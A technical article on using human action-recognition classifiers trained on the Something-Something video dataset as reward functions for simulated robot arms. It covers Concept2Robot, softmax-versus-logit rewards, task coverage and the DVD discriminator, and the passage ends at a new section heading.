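# Human action-recognition classifiers as reward functions for robots

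## Human activity videos, action classifiers and robot rewards

A reward function scores a robot's behaviour, giving higher scores when the robot does the task better. Robots that learn by trial and error need one, but most household tasks have no ready-made reward function. Computer vision researchers have trained networks to recognise human actions in short videos, such as closing something or pouring something into something, and a roboticist can run the same network on a video of a robot. If the score for "closing something" rises as the arm pushes a drawer shut, that score might serve as the reward.

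Reinforcement learning is the technical name for the trial and error. At each step t the robot receives a state sₜ (here a camera image) and takes an action aₜ, after which the world moves to a new state. The learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so as to raise the expected total reward over an episode of T steps:

E[ Σₜ R(sₜ) ], t = 1, …, T

R is the only part of this formula that specifies the task. The algorithm will tend towards shutting the drawer if R is high when the drawer is shut, and towards hovering if R is high whenever the gripper hovers near the front of the drawer.

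In a simulator, writing R is often easy, because the programmer can read the drawer's position from the physics engine and reward the robot for bringing it to zero. In a real kitchen, a hand-written rule would have to find the drawer in the pixels and work out how far open it is, in any lighting and with the arm partly in the way, and the next task would need a new rule. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, say that a general-purpose robot needs a reward that carries over to new scenes, tasks and objects and uses only the robot's own sensors. They also observe that one image is often not enough. For the task "move two objects apart", the right reward depends on how close together the objects were at the start, so they make R a function of video by letting it depend on the last H images instead of the current one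 alone.

A robot could in principle learn from its own recordings, but there are not enough of them. *Learning by Watching* (Eze and Crick, 2024), a survey of robot learning from video, describes even the large recent robot datasets as expensive to make and recorded in controlled settings that poorly resemble the places where robots would work. Someone also has to keep the robot safe and put the objects back after each attempt. Videos of people handling objects, by contrast, already exist in great numbers.

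### From a video to a score, and from a score to an action

An action classifier takes a short video and scores each action in a fixed list. The raw score zₖ for action k is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier has only three actions, closing, opening and holding, and gives a clip logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the logit for opening from 1 to 3 while keeping the others fixed lowers the probability of closing to 0.26. Lowering all three original logits by five leaves the probabilities unchanged. A class probability is therefore relative to the other actions on the list, and it can be high for a clip that doesn't closely resemble any of them.

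Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. For one clip, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 when closing has probability 0.67 and 1.35 when it has probability 0.26.

The robot also needs a way to choose actions that score well. Reinforcement learning can provide one, but it requires many attempts. Visual model predictive control replaces most of these attempts with predicted video. Engineers first train a second network, a video prediction model, on the robot's own recordings. The model takes the current image and a candidate sequence of actions and generates the frames the camera would record if the robot carried them out. The reward function scores each predicted video, and the robot executes the sequence with the highest score.

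There are far too many sequences to try them all: an arm that takes four numbers per step, planning twenty steps ahead, has eighty numbers to choose. The cross-entropy method is a common way to search. The planner

1. draws a batch of action sequences from a broad probability distribution,
2. predicts and scores the video for each,
3. keeps the best few and fits a new, narrower distribution to them,
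4. draws again from that distribution, and repeats.

Chen and colleagues plan this way. The method needs only the scores, not their derivatives, which is convenient when one large network scores the output of another. It will also find and select sequences whose high scores come from badly predicted frames, because it ranks sequences by score alone.

Chen and colleagues use both the cross-entropy loss and the cross-entropy method in one system, and the similar names can cause confusion. Engineers train a classifier network with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. The cross-entropy method searches for actions after the network's weights are fixed.

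### A dataset of small physical acts

Most attempts to turn action recognition into reward have used one dataset, Something-Something, which Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. They gave crowd workers labels and asked them to film matching videos, whereas the usual method is to collect videos and pay people to label them. The labels are templates with gaps, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]". Each worker picked a template, chose the objects, filmed the action and typed in the objects' names. Software checked each upload for length and uniqueness, and a human operator then checked that it was correct.

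The 2017 release contains 108,499 clips in 174 classes, with an average length of 4.03 seconds. Its 1,133 workers submitted 23,137 different object names, which Goyal and colleagues estimate represent at least a few thousand distinct objects, after allowing for variant spellings and the like. Classes average about 620 clips, ranging from 77 for "Poking a hole into [some substance]" to 986 for "Holding [something]". Each worker's clips are all in either the training data or the test data, so the test measures recognition of actions by new people in new rooms, but not by robots.

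Version 2 keeps the 174 classes and roughly doubles the number of clips. Chen and colleagues give the total as 220,837, but the 168,913 training clips, 24,777 validation clips and 27,157 test clips listed in *Context-Aware Network Based on Multi-scale Spatio-temporal Attention for Action Recognition in Videos* (2025) add up to 220,847. The smaller total is probably a one-digit error.

Other video datasets are less useful for a robot arm. Goyal and colleagues complain that the collections of their day concentrated on sports, or on film scenes with labels like "getting out of a car" and "fighting". *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes Kinetics, a later and much larger collection, as having clips of around ten seconds and classes such as kayaking and ironing. Some of these activities, such as kayaking, are irrelevant to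 a tabletop arm. A more serious problem is that a network can often get such labels right from a single frame. It can recognize kayaking from the water, paddle and boat, whether or not anybody is moving. Similarly, a reward that responds to the presence of a drawer would be the same before and after the robot closed it. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which introduces a video network from Meta, divides recognition benchmarks into appearance tasks, which generally need only one frame, and motion tasks, which need several. It puts Something-Something among the motion tasks.

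Something-Something labels name a change to an object without specifying the object. "Closing [something]" covers drawers, boxes and laptops, so a network has to find what these have in common. The actions are short and mostly within reach of one or two hands at a table, where most research robots also work. Many actions have an opposite, and a reward function must distinguish the two even though a video of a drawer closing looks much like a video of one opening played backwards. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, tested four pretrained video networks for this by reversing clips, which changes only the order of the frames. For each network, they multiplied the share of changed predictions that landed on the opposite action by how far the network's internal representation had moved. The V-JEPA networks scored 2.4 times as high on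 this measure as VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, and nine times as high as VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos to text. A good Something-Something label therefore does not guarantee that every network will use the direction of motion to predict it.

Some classes are not suitable robot tasks. "Turning the camera left while filming [something]" moves no object, and "Showing a photo of [something] to the camera" is something few people would want a robot arm to do.

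### Pretending, and why the dataset contains it

Goyal and colleagues expected networks to take shortcuts. A network might identify the object from one frame and guess the action from the hand's position, the overall speed or even camera shake. To make this harder, they arranged most of the labels into action groups, which contain similar actions with small physical differences, and encouraged workers to film several actions from a group with the same object. One group includes poking something so lightly that it hardly moves, poking it so that it moves slightly and poking it so that it falls over, with nearly the same hand motion each time and only the object's response differing.

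Some groups include pretended actions. In one clip, a worker puts a cup behind a box. In another, the worker pretends to do so but doesn't leave the cup there. A network has to use the cup's final position to tell the two apart. This is the most attractive part of the design for use as a reward, because it makes the label depend more on the result and less on the gesture.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested their four networks on 1,992 clips from 22 pretending classes. They kept each pretrained network frozen and trained only a small classifier on top of it. The V-JEPA networks beat VideoMAEv2 on virtually every class, and their lead was largest where the only clue is missing contact, such as an empty grasp or a tilted jug from which nothing flows. The same two classes were hardest for all four networks, which Alrasheed and colleagues attribute to inherently ambiguous movements. That seems plausible,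 although the four networks could also share a weakness. A person pretending to pick up a cup also moves smoothly and skillfully, unlike a robot that gropes for the cup and misses.

### Recognition accuracy, 2017 to 2026

The first results were poor. On all 174 classes, the baseline network of Goyal and colleagues had a top-1 error of 88.5%, meaning that its highest-scoring label was right for 11.5% of clips, compared with about 0.6% for random guessing. Their smaller experiments suggest that this was partly because finer distinctions depended more on motion, which the networks of 2017 handled poorly. On ten easy, merged classes, a network that averaged features from single frames had an error of 54.7%, against 47.5% for one that processed short stretches of video. On forty classes, the gap widened to 79.2% against 66.2%.

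Action classifiers have improved greatly since 2017. On version 1, which allows a fair comparison with 2017, *Exploring High-Order Self-Similarity for Video Understanding* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.3%. The same model gets 75.3% on version 2, which nearly everyone now uses. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reaches 77.7% on version 2, up from 77.3% for *V-JEPA 2* in 2025. That is the top of the range for 2025 and 2026, but a supplement to *OmniVec* (2024), a system trained on several kinds of data besides video, reports 85.4%.

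Apart from that figure, progress since 2023 has been slow. Earlier results listed in Lu, Jian and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Video Transformers for Action Understanding with VLM-aided Training*, rise from 62.4% to 77.2%. Lu and colleagues claim 83.4% for their own method, but this is inconsistent with the 2.6-point lead they report over VideoMAEv2, which their table lists at 77.0%. Meta's networks now score about 77% with the main network frozen, which is harder than retraining all of it for the benchmark. However, *ALPS* (2026), a comparison of visual encoders, notes that *V-JEPA 2* had Something-Something v2 in its pretraining data and treats its score as an in-domain reference rather than a test of transfer to unfamiliar video.

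Video from a robot's camera differs from the ordinary video used to train these networks, but a result from Alrasheed and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. They also attached each of their four frozen networks to an identical prediction model and a cross-entropy-method planner, in a simulated robot environment with a drawer to open and a door to close. The planner nearly always succeeded with the V-JEPA networks and failed in most episodes with the other two. Features learned from ordinary video can evidently be useful for images of a robot. But in that experiment the network supplied a description of the scene, the prediction model had been trained on the robot environment, and no human-action label was used to judge the robot's performance.

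Concept2Robot uses the score of a 174-way Something-Something classifier directly as a reward. Top-1 accuracy is a weak guide to how well such a reward will work. It measures how often the right label comes first on clips where a person performed one of the 174 actions. A reward has to rank many attempts at a single action, from useless to finished, and a classifier with perfect accuracy could still give a half-closed drawer and a closed one the same score. The cross-entropy loss does not penalise this, and human clips contain few of the failed attempts that make up most of a robot's early experience. The arm, the camera angle and often the rendering are also new to the network.

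## Using an action classifier's score as the reward

The simplest way to get a reward from an action classifier is to record the robot, run the classifier on the recording and use the score for the desired action. Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues did this in simulation for 78 manipulation tasks in *Concept2Robot* (2020; journal version 2021). They wanted to train one policy to turn a written instruction and an image of the scene into an arm motion, without writing a reward for each task or having people steer the arm through it. They first used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each task, then used imitation learning to merge these into one.

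*Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024), a survey, lists other ways to get a reward from video, such as computing how probable the robot's video is under a video prediction model or measuring how closely the robot's view resembles a goal image or a demonstration. A classifier doesn't require a goal image or demonstration, because the action's name determines which score to use, but the action must be one of the 174 on the list.

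### One training episode

*Concept2Robot 2.0*, by Singh and Liao, builds on the original code and describes in detail how it works. The robot is a Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, simulated in the PyBullet physics engine. A training episode goes as follows.

1. A fixed camera takes a colour image of the initial scene, 120 by 160 pixels.
2. An image network turns the picture into 256 numbers and a language network turns the instruction into 128. A further network combines them and outputs a complete motion.
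3. The arm carries out the motion while the camera records up to 49 frames. The policy gets no further images, so it cannot change the motion on the way. Engineers call this open-loop control.
4. The classifier scores the recording, and its score for the target action becomes the reward.

The policy does not list 49 positions for the gripper. It outputs a goal pose g and a force f(t) for each time step, and these determine the motion through the equation

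ÿ(t) = kₚ(g − y(t)) − k_d ẏ(t) + f(t)

Here y is the gripper's pose, which has seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the fingers are open. Its velocity is ẏ and its acceleration is ÿ. The first term pulls the gripper towards the goal like a spring, with strength kₚ, and the second damps the motion. The forces can bend the gripper's path or change its speed. One goal and 49 forces, with seven numbers each, make 350 numbers. A conference reviewer of Shao and colleagues' paper called this design a clever way to ensure that the arm can physically perform the motions.

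The classifier is a stack of 3D convolutions, small filters that span several frames as well as several pixels and so can respond to movement. According to Chen and colleagues, who reused the design, every filter spans three frames, and the layers shrink the image but keep every frame. Each layer therefore extends the view by two frames, so a feature in the eleventh layer depends on 23 consecutive frames, nearly half an episode. The classifier's training data contained no robot videos, and its weights stayed fixed while the robot learned. Chen and colleagues say the training data was version 2 of Something-Something, but Singh and Liao's figure of 108,000 clips matches version 1.

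### Searching for a better motion

In each episode, the policy chooses a whole trajectory and gets one reward, and then the simulator resets the scene. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, where the context is the initial image and instruction. This problem is easier than the general reinforcement learning problem, in which an action also changes the situations the robot will face later.

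Two networks learn together. The actor is the policy: given the initial state s, it outputs a trajectory. The critic takes s and a trajectory a and outputs Q(s, a), a prediction of the reward. The system stores each trajectory with the reward it earned, and training repeatedly draws a batch from this store and adjusts the networks to reduce two losses:

critic loss = (r − Q(s, a))²

actor loss = −Q(s, actor(s))

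The first loss trains the critic to predict the classifier's score from the initial scene and the planned motion. The second updates the actor to raise the critic's prediction, with the critic's weights fixed. The actor can't learn directly from the classifier in this way, because a physics simulator and a renderer turn the trajectory into the video, and the method takes no derivatives through them. This technique is called deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG). The critic's target in DDPG usually also includes the predicted value of the next state, but here the actor makes only one choice, so there is no next state.

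The actor proposes a trajectory, and the cross-entropy method then searches near it for one with a higher predicted reward. The reviewer asked why this search was needed once the critic had been trained. It is probably needed because the critic's gradient gives the actor only a direction for its next small step, while sampling can find a better trajectory farther away.

Chen and colleagues' planner has to predict and score a video for every candidate. In *Concept2Robot*, the critic evaluates each candidate, and the classifier scores only the trajectory that the arm executes. Evaluating a candidate therefore takes less compute, and the classifier's score also provides a check on the critic. If the search selects a trajectory because the critic's estimate is too high, the classifier returns a lower score and the next updates correct the critic. Nothing in training corrects the classifier when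 its score is too high.

According to Singh and Liao, the original single-task policies usually trained for weeks, over 100,000 episodes. At that rate, 78 tasks would need 7.8 million episodes. At ten seconds per episode, a real arm would need about two and a half years, not counting the time to put the objects back.

Much of this shortfall may come from the policy network rather than from the reward. Singh and Liao kept the classifier as the reward but replaced the policy's image and language networks with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. After 10,000 episodes, their policies succeeded in 99.8% of tests at pushing something from left to right, 99% at pulling it from left to right and 63.2% at putting something behind something. The original policies had reached 95%, 88% and 51%. The original policy remained better only at moving something closer to something, by 88% to 74.8%.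 So for at least three tasks, the classifier's scores could be used to train better policies than the original ones. The comparison slightly favors the new policies, however, because Singh and Liao checked each policy every 1,000 episodes against a hand-written test of success and kept the best version. A robot trained with only the classifier would have no such test.

Shao and colleagues also wrote a success test for each task, but used it to evaluate the policies, not to train them. A policy passes the test for putting one thing behind another if the object in the gripper ends up behind the stationary one.

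### Merging the single-task policies

While the robot practises one task, the instruction is the same in every episode, so the policy doesn't need it. In the second stage, Shao and colleagues train a new policy on all the tasks, to produce the motion that the relevant single-task policy would produce for the same scene. This new policy needs the instruction, because the same image of a box on a table could come with an instruction to push the box left, push it right or lift it.

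Shao and colleagues report that the merged policy learned a large share of the 78 tasks, coped with changes to the environment and in some cases followed new instructions similar to the old ones. A single policy trained on all the rewards at once could neglect some tasks, because the classifier may score a good push at 0.9 and an equally good attempt at another action at only 0.2. Imitation avoids this problem because the policy copies both motions regardless of their scores. But it also copies the single-task policies' mistakes, including any motion they learned because the classifier scored it too highly.

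### Class probability or logit

Singh and Liao describe the reward as the classifier's confidence. For target action k this is the class probability:

r = p(k | clip)

An alternative is to use the logit zₖ itself as the reward. Suppose a robot pushes a box to the right, and a classifier with three classes gives the clip a logit of 4 for the target class, "pushing left to right", 2 for "pushing something with something" and 1 for the third class. The probability of the target is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.84. If the arm is clearly visible and looks like a tool, and this raises the second logit to 5, the probability drops to 54.6 / 205.7, or 0.27, although the push is the same and the target logit is still 4.

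Softmax makes the labels compete, even when two of them describe the same event. Canberk's *State of Video Understanding Models as Robot Task Verifiers* raises this problem for a robot arm. An arm pushing a box can fairly be called "pushing something with something", so that label is not exactly a mistake.

If the arm raised the second logit equally in every clip, the clips would stay in the right order, because the probability rises with the target logit when the other logits are fixed. The order can change when the effect varies between clips. Suppose that in another attempt the arm barely enters the picture, the box hardly moves, and the three logits are 2, 1 and 1. The probability is 0.58, more than twice the 0.27 for the proper push. A search that maximised probability would therefore select the useless attempt, even though maximising the target logit would select the push.

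The probability also responds weakly to improvement at the start of training. If all 174 logits are equal, the target's probability is 0.006, and raising its logit by one increases the probability to 0.015. The critic has to detect that difference of about 0.01 among other variation between clips. If the reward were the logit instead, the same improvement would raise it by one.

The logit has a different weakness because training does not fix its overall level. Logits of 9, 7 and 6 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 1, but the reward would be 9 in the first case and 4 in the second. A search could therefore find a motion that gets a high reward by raising every logit, perhaps just because the robot moves a lot. The logit also doesn't reflect evidence for the opposite action. If a robot pushes a box to the right and then drags it back, the logit for "pushing left to right" might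 stay high, but the probability of that action would fall as the logit for the return movement rose.

One could apply softmax only to the target and the actions that conflict with it, so that another name for the same action would not count against the target. In the example, leaving out "pushing something with something" gives the push a probability of 0.95 with or without a conspicuous arm. But somebody would have to sort the labels for every task, which would bring back some of the manual work that the classifier was meant to remove. Canberk recommends the plain logit, which generally tracked success better in trials with a later classifier.

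### One score for the whole clip

The classifier gives one score for the whole recording, whereas a hand-written reward could score every step by how far the box had moved. If the arm pushes the box well for thirty frames and then knocks it off the table, the score may be low, but it doesn't show which part of the motion lowered it. The critic can learn this only by comparing many trajectories, some in which the arm knocks the box off the table and some in which it doesn't.

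Open-loop control makes the problem manageable. A policy that chose a new action at every frame would make 49 choices before receiving any reward, and each would alter the images on which later choices depended. The learning algorithm would have to work out how much each choice contributed to a single score. *Concept2Robot* makes only one choice, so the whole score applies to it, though that choice consists of up to 350 numbers. However, the robot can't react to changes during the motion, so if the cup slips or rolls, the arm still completes the motion as planned.

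The score also depends on where the recording starts and stops. A clip that starts after the push shows a box sitting on the right, and one that runs too long may show the arm pulling back, which could resemble a different action. According to Canberk, earlier systems gave the classifier 16 frames spaced evenly over the whole trajectory. Canberk compared this with shorter windows for a simulated robot grasping a banana, using VideoMAE, a newer network trained on Something-Something version 2. Even spacing over the whole trajectory scored 0.87 on Canberk's measure of performance, against 0.71 and 0.73 for two ways of choosing a window that finished near the end. This is surprising because the grasp happens in the second half, but Canberk suggests that some footage before the grasp helps. The test covers only one action and one object, and Canberk still considers the choice of window minor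 as long as the window is reasonable.

This makes one later comparison harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues tested the same classifier against their own reward function in simulation, they planned each 60-frame attempt as three separate 20-frame pieces. The classifier scored each piece from predicted video, although its training clips showed people performing whole actions. Chen and colleagues' own network had trained on clips of 20 to 40 frames, so the short pieces probably suited it better, although they expected the choice of planner not to affect which reward function performed better.

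A score for the whole clip doesn't define how much of an action is enough. Canberk asks whether the classifier's confidence would fall if a robot pushed an object too far. A robot told to push one object towards another might also keep going and push both. The label "pushing something from left to right" doesn't rule out either outcome.

Even so, a graded score can be more useful than a correct judgement of success or failure. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, trained policies on 68 tasks with different rewards, using the same combination of DDPG and the cross-entropy method each time. With their own reward, which comes from a video-language model, most policies did at least as well as those trained on a hand-written reward that recognised only success or failure. They think this is probably because their model gives partial credit to attempts that nearly succeed. A policy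 that has never succeeded gets only zeros from a success-or-failure reward, so it can't learn which of its attempts were better, as it could from scores of 0.1 and 0.3. An action classifier's probability can help in the same way if it rises as attempts get closer to success.

The classifier did worse than the video-language model on several tasks, including dropping a box onto a book and pushing a box off a book. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the templates don't name the objects. An instruction can specify dropping the box onto the book, but the reward has no term for "box" or "book". If a plate were also on the table, dropping the box onto it would fit the label equally well.

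### Scenes that a straight motion can solve

Canberk also objects that *Concept2Robot* succeeds at pushing, grasping and opening drawers in scenes where a single straight motion is enough. The equation for the trajectory makes this objection easy to examine. If the forces are zero, the gripper starts at rest at y₀ and the gains are the same in every direction, the solution is

y(t) = g + φ(t)(y₀ − g)

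where φ starts at 1 and settles at 0. Every position on the path then lies on the straight line through the start and the goal. A policy that outputs only a goal pose is therefore restricted to straight motions, apart from any deflection when the arm hits something.

Singh and Liao reproduce success rates from the original work for policies of this kind, alongside policies that also output forces.

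| Task | Goal pose only | Goal pose and forces |
|---|---|---|
| Moving something closer to something | 87% | 88% |
| Putting something behind something | 43% | 51% |
| Pushing something from left to right | 92% | 95% |
| Pulling something from left to right | 89% | 88% |

The forces make little difference on three of the four tasks. The largest gain, eight points, is on "putting something behind something", where a straight path may run into the object in front. Even this gain is uncertain, because each rate comes from 100 test episodes and the difference has a standard error of about seven points.

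These figures largely support Canberk's objection, at least for the four tasks. They also show that the tasks demanded little of the classifier. Training a policy restricted to straight motions means finding seven numbers instead of 350, so a reward that roughly ranks the end points may be enough. Success in such scenes is weak evidence that the same reward could guide a robot around an obstacle or through several steps, though the scenes did not test whether it would fail there.

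Canberk's own plan goes only a little further. The robot would choose two points, move to the first, then to the second and back to the first, which is enough to grasp an object or pull a drawer open. Canberk expects precise grasping to be the hardest part of picking something up, because few of the motions a robot tries at first end with the object in its grip.

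## How many labelled human actions become robot tasks

A classifier trained on Something-Something can score a robot clip against any of 174 labels, but roboticists have turned fewer than half of them into tasks. Shao and colleagues simulated 78 (45%). Yang and colleagues rebuilt the environments to compare reward functions and kept 68 (39%).

The 78 and the 68 are counts of scenes that the two teams built, so neither percentage measures how often the reward works. A robot task could count as covered if the dataset has a label for it, if engineers can build a scene in which an arm could do it, or if a robot trained on the classifier's score learns to do it. As a measure of the reward itself, task coverage is the share of labels whose scores train a robot successfully.

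### Finding a label for a robot task

The Something-Something dataset covers almost every robot task if a matching label is enough. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) presents a method that learns a distance measure from the dataset's videos without using their labels, but it also reports how many human clips come closest to five robot tasks.

| Robot task | Clips of the closest action | Clips of the closest object | Clips with both |
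|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 1,296 (closing something) | 619 (drawer) | 62 |
| Pushing a cup forward | 937 (moving something away from the camera) | 951 (mug) | 4 |
| Turning a faucet to the right | 3,199 (pushing something from left to right) | 28 (faucet) | 0 |

According to *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, templates like "Moving something up" are so general that it is difficult to find a manipulation task unrelated to all 174. But even a related template may match the task only loosely. A faucet handle turns about a fixed axis, while a pushed box slides along the table, so a network may learn little about turning faucets from 3,199 clips of pushing.

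One label can also cover many robot tasks. Goyal and colleagues point out that "opening" looks drastically different for a door, a zipper, a bag and a mouth. A robot that can open a drawer has learned only one kind of opening, but "Opening something" would still be included in a count of learned labels.

Some researchers avoid the problem by not applying the human labels to robot actions. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a network to classify human actions, then adapts it with robot demonstrations.

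### Building the scenes

Yang and colleagues dropped ten of the original 78 environments, either because the arm could not do the task or because the action did not fit the instruction. For some of the remaining 68, they changed the scene or wrote a new reward by hand so that the action matched the instruction. The original figure was therefore slightly too high, even as a count of scenes. They say the other 96 labels need two arms or involve actions, such as tearing, that are hard to simulate in PyBullet.

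That explanation fits only some of the missing labels. Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, lists all 174 labels under the same numbers as Yang and colleagues' task list, so comparing the two lists shows which 106 are absent. The sorting below is based on each label's wording and is only a guess at why the label is absent.

| Likely obstacle | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person only pretends | 20 | Pretending to open something without actually opening it |
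| The person bends, tears, stretches, squeezes, twists or pierces something, or tries to | 13 | Tearing something into two pieces |
| The action involves liquid or loose material | 13 | Pouring something into something |
| The person shows something to the viewer | 7 | Showing that something is empty |
| The camera moves | 6 | Turning the camera left while filming something |
| Something falls or collides, with no person mentioned | 5 | Something falling like a rock |
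| The person places several objects in turn | 5 | Stacking number of something |
| Two objects move at once | 4 | Moving something and something so they pass each other |
| Other, often with no clear obstacle | 33 | Putting something onto something |

Most of the bending and tearing labels require two hands and a soft or breakable object. Two hands would also be the natural way to move two objects at once. One arm can place several objects in turn, but it has to grasp and release repeatedly, which hardly suits a policy that chooses a single goal pose without observing the scene again.

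A robot arm can physically pretend to open a box, and Yang and colleagues kept two of the 22 pretending labels as tasks, for poking and throwing. They probably left out the other 20 because nobody wants a robot to do these things, but those labels can still improve the reward. Nine of them are pretended versions of tasks among the 68, including opening, closing and picking up. If the reward is a class probability, a high score for "Pretending to pick something up" lowers the reward for "Picking something up", as it should when the gripper closes without grasping the object.

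The last row of the table is the most surprising, because some of its 33 labels seem about as hard as actions that did become tasks. The row includes "Putting something onto something" and "Lifting something up completely, then letting it drop down", while the 68 tasks include "Putting something on a surface" and "Lifting something up completely without letting it drop down". Some of the 33 may be among the ten environments that Yang and colleagues dropped, and a few, such as attaching one thing to another so that it sticks, look awkward to simulate. If all 33 worked, 101 labels (58%) would have a scene. The 39% figure therefore partly reflects how much work the engineers put in, as well as the limits of one arm and a simulator.

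Many of the 68 tasks are also similar to one another. Dropping, holding, poking, pulling and pushing account for 28 of them, and many of these differ only in direction or in where the object ends up. A box appears in 52 of the 68. Some scenes match their labels only loosely. The robot folds a book where a person might fold a towel, and for "Pushing something so that it falls off the table" it pushes a box off another box.

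The 68 simulated labels make up a larger share of the dataset's clips than of its labels. They have 108,901 of the 220,847 clips, or 49%, according to counts published by Qualcomm, the chip company that distributes the dataset. They average about 1,600 clips each, compared with about 1,060 for the other labels, so the classifier has had more training on the actions that the robot can attempt.

### Learning the tasks

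Shao and colleagues built scenes for only 78 of the labels, so at most 45% could become robot tasks in their simulation. Their merged policy learned "a large percentage" of the 78.

The number of tasks counted as learned also depends on the pass mark. The original policy for "putting something behind something" succeeded in 51% of attempts, so it would count as learned with a pass mark of 50% but not 60%. These success rates come from the hand-written tests because, as Singh and Liao note, the classifier's score is only a proxy for success.

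The merged policy's success in changed environments and with some new instructions reveals little about the reward. The classifier is used only during training, and even then it never receives the instruction, because a programmer chooses which of its 174 outputs to use. If a policy trained on "pushing something from left to right" also follows "shove the box to the right", that is because of its language network.

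Yang and colleagues test the reward more directly in their comparison on the 68 tasks. They plot the success rate for each task but don't say how many tasks were learned in total. In the text, they compare only their own video-language reward with the hand-written rewards. That reward beat the classifier on most tasks, notably dropping a box onto a book and pushing a box off a book.

The classifier did well on at least six other tasks. Yang and colleagues later added distracting objects or moved the camera. They report the new success rates and how much these differed from those in the original scene, which together give the original rates.

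| Task in the original scene | Classifier's score as reward | Video-language reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box from left to right | 91% | 86% |
| Pushing a box onto a book | 91% | 93% |
| Moving a book up | 95% | 99% |
| Moving a book down | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a box away from another box | 97% | 97% |
| Moving a box closer to another box | 90% | 87% |

Both rewards average about 94% on these six tasks. That is a good result for the classifier, which had trained on no robot video, while the video-language model had trained on robot recordings of 12 of the 68 tasks. But the six are probably among the easier tasks, because a single straight motion could complete any of them, and there would be little point in testing a policy's robustness on a task it could not already do.

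Singh and Liao give the original success rates for four labels. The table adds four more, not counting pushing from left to right and moving something closer, which appear in both. Policies trained on the classifier's score reached a success rate of at least 88% for every one of these eight labels except "putting something behind something". The seven successful labels are 4% of the list, so task coverage in these simulations lies between 4% and 45%. It is probably well above 4%, because the seven come from two small tables and not from a full count.

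### What the templates leave out

The missing object names, which Yang and colleagues blame for the poor result on dropping a box onto a book, affect the score in a simple way. An ideal classifier's probability for a template is a sum over all the ways of filling the gaps:

P(dropping something onto something) = Σ P(dropping a onto b), over all pairs of different objects a and b

Two objects on the table form two ordered pairs, three form six, and four form twelve. The instruction refers to only one pair. Suppose the table holds a box, a book and a cup. If the box lands on the cup, the probability might be 0.85 for "box onto cup" and 0.05 for "box onto book". If it lands on the book, the two numbers swap. A reward that sums them is 0.90 in both cases, so the robot gets the same reward for the wrong result as for the right one.

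This ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. The original scene presumably contained only a box and a book, so there was little to confuse. The classifier also trained a policy that pushed a box onto a book in 91% of attempts, but it did badly when the task was to push a box off a book, even though both labels have two gaps and both tasks use the same objects. A shortage of human video doesn't explain the difference either. Qualcomm counts only 419 clips of pushing something onto something, compared with 687 of pushing something off of something and 1,623 of dropping something onto something.

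Competition between labels may partly explain this. A box that the robot drops onto a book also fits "Something falling like a rock", and one that it pushes off a book comes close to "Pushing something so that it falls off the table". If the reward was the probability of the intended label, these other labels would have lowered it. A variant of Yang and colleagues' explanation could also hold: a network may be bad at detecting whether a box or a book is on top if its training never required it to distinguish them.

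The ambiguity can cause more failures when distracting objects are present. In a test that added them, the success rate of policies trained on the classifier's score fell from 91% to 37% at pushing a box from left to right, and from 97% to 53% at moving one box away from another. With the video-language reward, whose instructions name the objects, success at moving the box away stayed about the same, at 99%, as expected if names help. But success at pushing the box fell from 86% to 66% even with the name, so the distracting objects seem to cause some of the loss by themselves.

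A template should at least keep the reward from depending on which object is used. In another test, the robot had to push a cup instead of a box onto a book. The policy trained with the classifier succeeded in 18% of attempts, compared with 70% for the one trained with the video-language reward. A cup can tip or roll, and the robot had not encountered it before, so the failures may be due as much to the policy as to the reward.

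According to Qualcomm, the training and validation clips also have annotations that include the object names missing from the class labels, such as "Putting a cup onto a table", with 30,408 unique objects in total. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot make much use of these names, because a template with two gaps would need about 925 million classes to cover every ordered pair of objects. A model that takes a sentence as input doesn't need such a list.

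*Grounding Predicates through Actions* (Migimatsu and Bohg, 2021), by two of the *Concept2Robot* researchers, takes a different approach, based on what an action label implies about the scene before and after the action. If somebody puts a cup on a table, the cup is not on the table at the start and is on it at the end. The method uses such conditions to label the states in activity videos automatically, then trains a network to judge the relation between two objects that the user marks with bounding boxes. The network matched fully supervised ones with a fraction of the labelling effort, and a version trained on human video supported closed-loop task planning in the real world. Such a network can check whether a particular box is on a particular book, provided that something else has already located both in the robot's camera image.

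## Judging whether a robot clip and a human clip show the same task

An action classifier can score a robot clip only against a fixed list of actions. Chen and colleagues' Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) instead compares the robot clip with a clip of a person and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the two are to show the same task. A user who wants a drawer closed supplies a video of someone closing one, and the robot's reward is DVD's score for the pair.

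DVD also differs from the *Concept2Robot* classifier in its training data. Shao and colleagues used a classifier trained only on videos of people, whereas DVD trains on human clips and a small number of robot clips. If DVD does better, either difference could be the reason.

### Training on triplets of clips

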